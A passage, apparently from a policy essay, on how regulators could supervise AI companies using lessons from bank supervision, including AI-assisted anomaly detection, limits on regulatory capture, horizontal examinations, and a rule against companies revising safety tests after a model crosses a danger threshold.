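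Tarullo suggests that AI could make up for some of the missing expertise. An agency's own model would search bank data and documents for anything unusual, and supervisors would have to report what they did about each warning. The reporting matters because a Federal Reserve model had already flagged a possible cash problem at SVB, and the public record shows no follow-up. An AI regulator would face an added difficulty because the best models for the job come from the companies it supervises.

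Supervisors who know a company's secrets would also be targets for spies, as Wills warns. They could do the most sensitive work on the company's own computers, so the government would never hold a copy of the model.

To limit capture, a regulator could move supervisors between companies every few years and make them wait before taking a job at one. Both rules would make it harder to recruit from such a small pool. An easier method is to ask every company the same question in the same week. A supervisor who is too fond of one company will find it harder to excuse its weak answer if three others gave better ones. Bank regulators call such comparisons horizontal examinations, and Tarullo reports that the Federal Reserve has recently restricted them.

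Supervisors would also need to be able to act before they are certain. It would help if a senior official had to answer a supervisor's request for tougher action within, say, two weeks. Tarullo expects only a modest benefit from this kind of reform, since it wouldn't help a supervisor who is afraid to ask.

JPMorgan in January 2012 and SVB in April 2022 each exceeded a risk limit and got back under it by changing the risk model. A firmer rule could deal with the same trick at AI companies. If an AI model crosses a danger threshold and the company then revises the test, the old result should stand until a supervisor accepts the new test. The supervisor would only have to prove that the company changed the test after getting a bad result, not that the model was dangerous.
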